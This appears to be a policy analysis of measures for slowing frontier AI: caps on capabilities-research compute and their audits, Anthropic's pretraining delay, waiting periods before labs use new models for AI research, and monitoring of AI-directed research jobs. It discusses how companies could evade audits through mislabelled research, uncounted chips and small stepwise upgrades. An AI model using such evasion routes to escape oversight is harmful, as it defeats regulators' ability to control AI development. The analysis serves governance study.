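Larsen and Dean doubt that the basic version of their audit could work against a company determined to evade it. With extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, according to the proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026). If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using the 15% allowed by the cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. The two loopholes that worry them most are compute that a company obtains elsewhere and capabilities research that it labels as something else.

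Each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, to help expose false labels. Larger projects would be more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute under those labels were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

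That requires defining which work counts. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes AI safer, but concede that many cases are unclear. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be perfectly clear but would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much.

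The same problem badly weakens the proposed treaty bans on research, but it does less damage here. An official's mistake under a ban can make useful safety work illegal, while a company under a cap can still do that work within its 15%. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested another way to avoid the argument, which is to require perhaps 70% of compute to go to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. A company could disguise capabilities research as safety work, but its competitors would then get the results.

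Research that needs hardly any compute is a more serious gap. Westover and Sheffield treat it as negligible, but Barnett's study found many innovations that needed very few chips. A company under the cap could prioritize such ideas, but it would still need many more chips to test them in a large model, so the cap should slow progress without stopping it.

In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get far more compute than before. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) instead considers taking compute from customers for safety research. In his economic model, using that compute early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting assumption. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. This is weak evidence against a cap, because the model assumes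 a limit on how much service customers can lose and nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Either policy needs an auditor who can tell how a company divides its chips.

### A six-week delay that may gain three days

Anthropic tried a simpler measure in November 2026, delaying the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

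The AI Futures Project modelled how much a six-week wait would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reports the result, thinks this is slightly too low, but the delay still seems to be much shorter than six weeks.

The delayed run recovers part of the lost time because research continued in the meantime, so it starts with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of work makes them about 13% more efficient, and at tenfold a year about 30%. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks against its competitors without much change in when someone builds a dangerous model.

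*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They can leak or be stolen while a company waits, and they may produce a sudden jump when training resumes. A cap on research compute slows the build-up of new methods, but it creates another overhang, since a company released from the cap could quickly move its chips back to research.

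### Limits on AI systems that do AI research

When AI does much of the research, a regulator could also restrict which models a company uses for it. California's November 2026 review recommended broader incident reporting, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that the state will also have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

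The compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose could supply early figures. For each research job, a company would record whether an AI agent had started it and which further jobs and agents it launched. A state agency could then track the share of research compute that AI directed each month, without learning the findings. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would combine such monitoring with a conditional limit. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, officials would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as running models for customers and developing new applications.

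Amodei proposes a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project has modelled these measures as well as its own:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
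| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | An intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

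All these figures come from one group's models, and that group also designed the measure with the largest estimated effect. The milestones also differ. The ranking is more believable than the numbers because the pretraining delay does not restrict research, the wait gives researchers slightly weaker tools, and the cap takes away most of their chips. But if the wait is long enough, the gap between it and the cap is smaller than the table suggests. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as longer waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

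The waiting period's main weakness is the phrase "significantly more capable". In the estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If officials applied it only to large ones, a company could upgrade its research model in many small steps and never wait.

### How much compute outsiders would still have to see

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI depends on knowing what companies do with their chips, even if the rule never mentions compute. To enforce a waiting period, for example, auditors have to check that no internal job runs the restricted model and that staff are not getting around the rule by using the version sold to customers or another company's model. A company with chips the auditors do not know about could ignore the wait.

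The argument is right about limits on research, but it applies less to duties to report:

| Rule | What officials need to see of compute |
|---|---|
| Adjustable threshold | The total FLOP behind each model |
| Test-based duties | Enough to know that a company is not training or using an untested model |
| Spending trigger | Very little, since accounts show who the law covers |
| Waiting period | Which model each internal job runs |
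| Cap on research compute | Every chip a company uses, and the purpose of each job |

A cap responds most directly to fast algorithmic progress, but it also needs the most detailed view of compute. It requires a log of all compute use, whereas a threshold requires only one number per model. At a company that cooperates, this log is easier to collect than it sounds, because the chips are in known buildings and the company already tracks their use. Collecting it also does not get harder as algorithms improve, because better methods can shrink a training run until the site no longer shows up in satellite images, but they do not remove chips from an inventory that auditors already hold.

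Efficiency gains do make each missing chip more important. If a company has the equivalent of one million H100s and the auditors' 6% error applies to the total, 60,000 chips could go uncounted. At 30% of their peak speed, those chips could complete two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in about 130 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than one such run.
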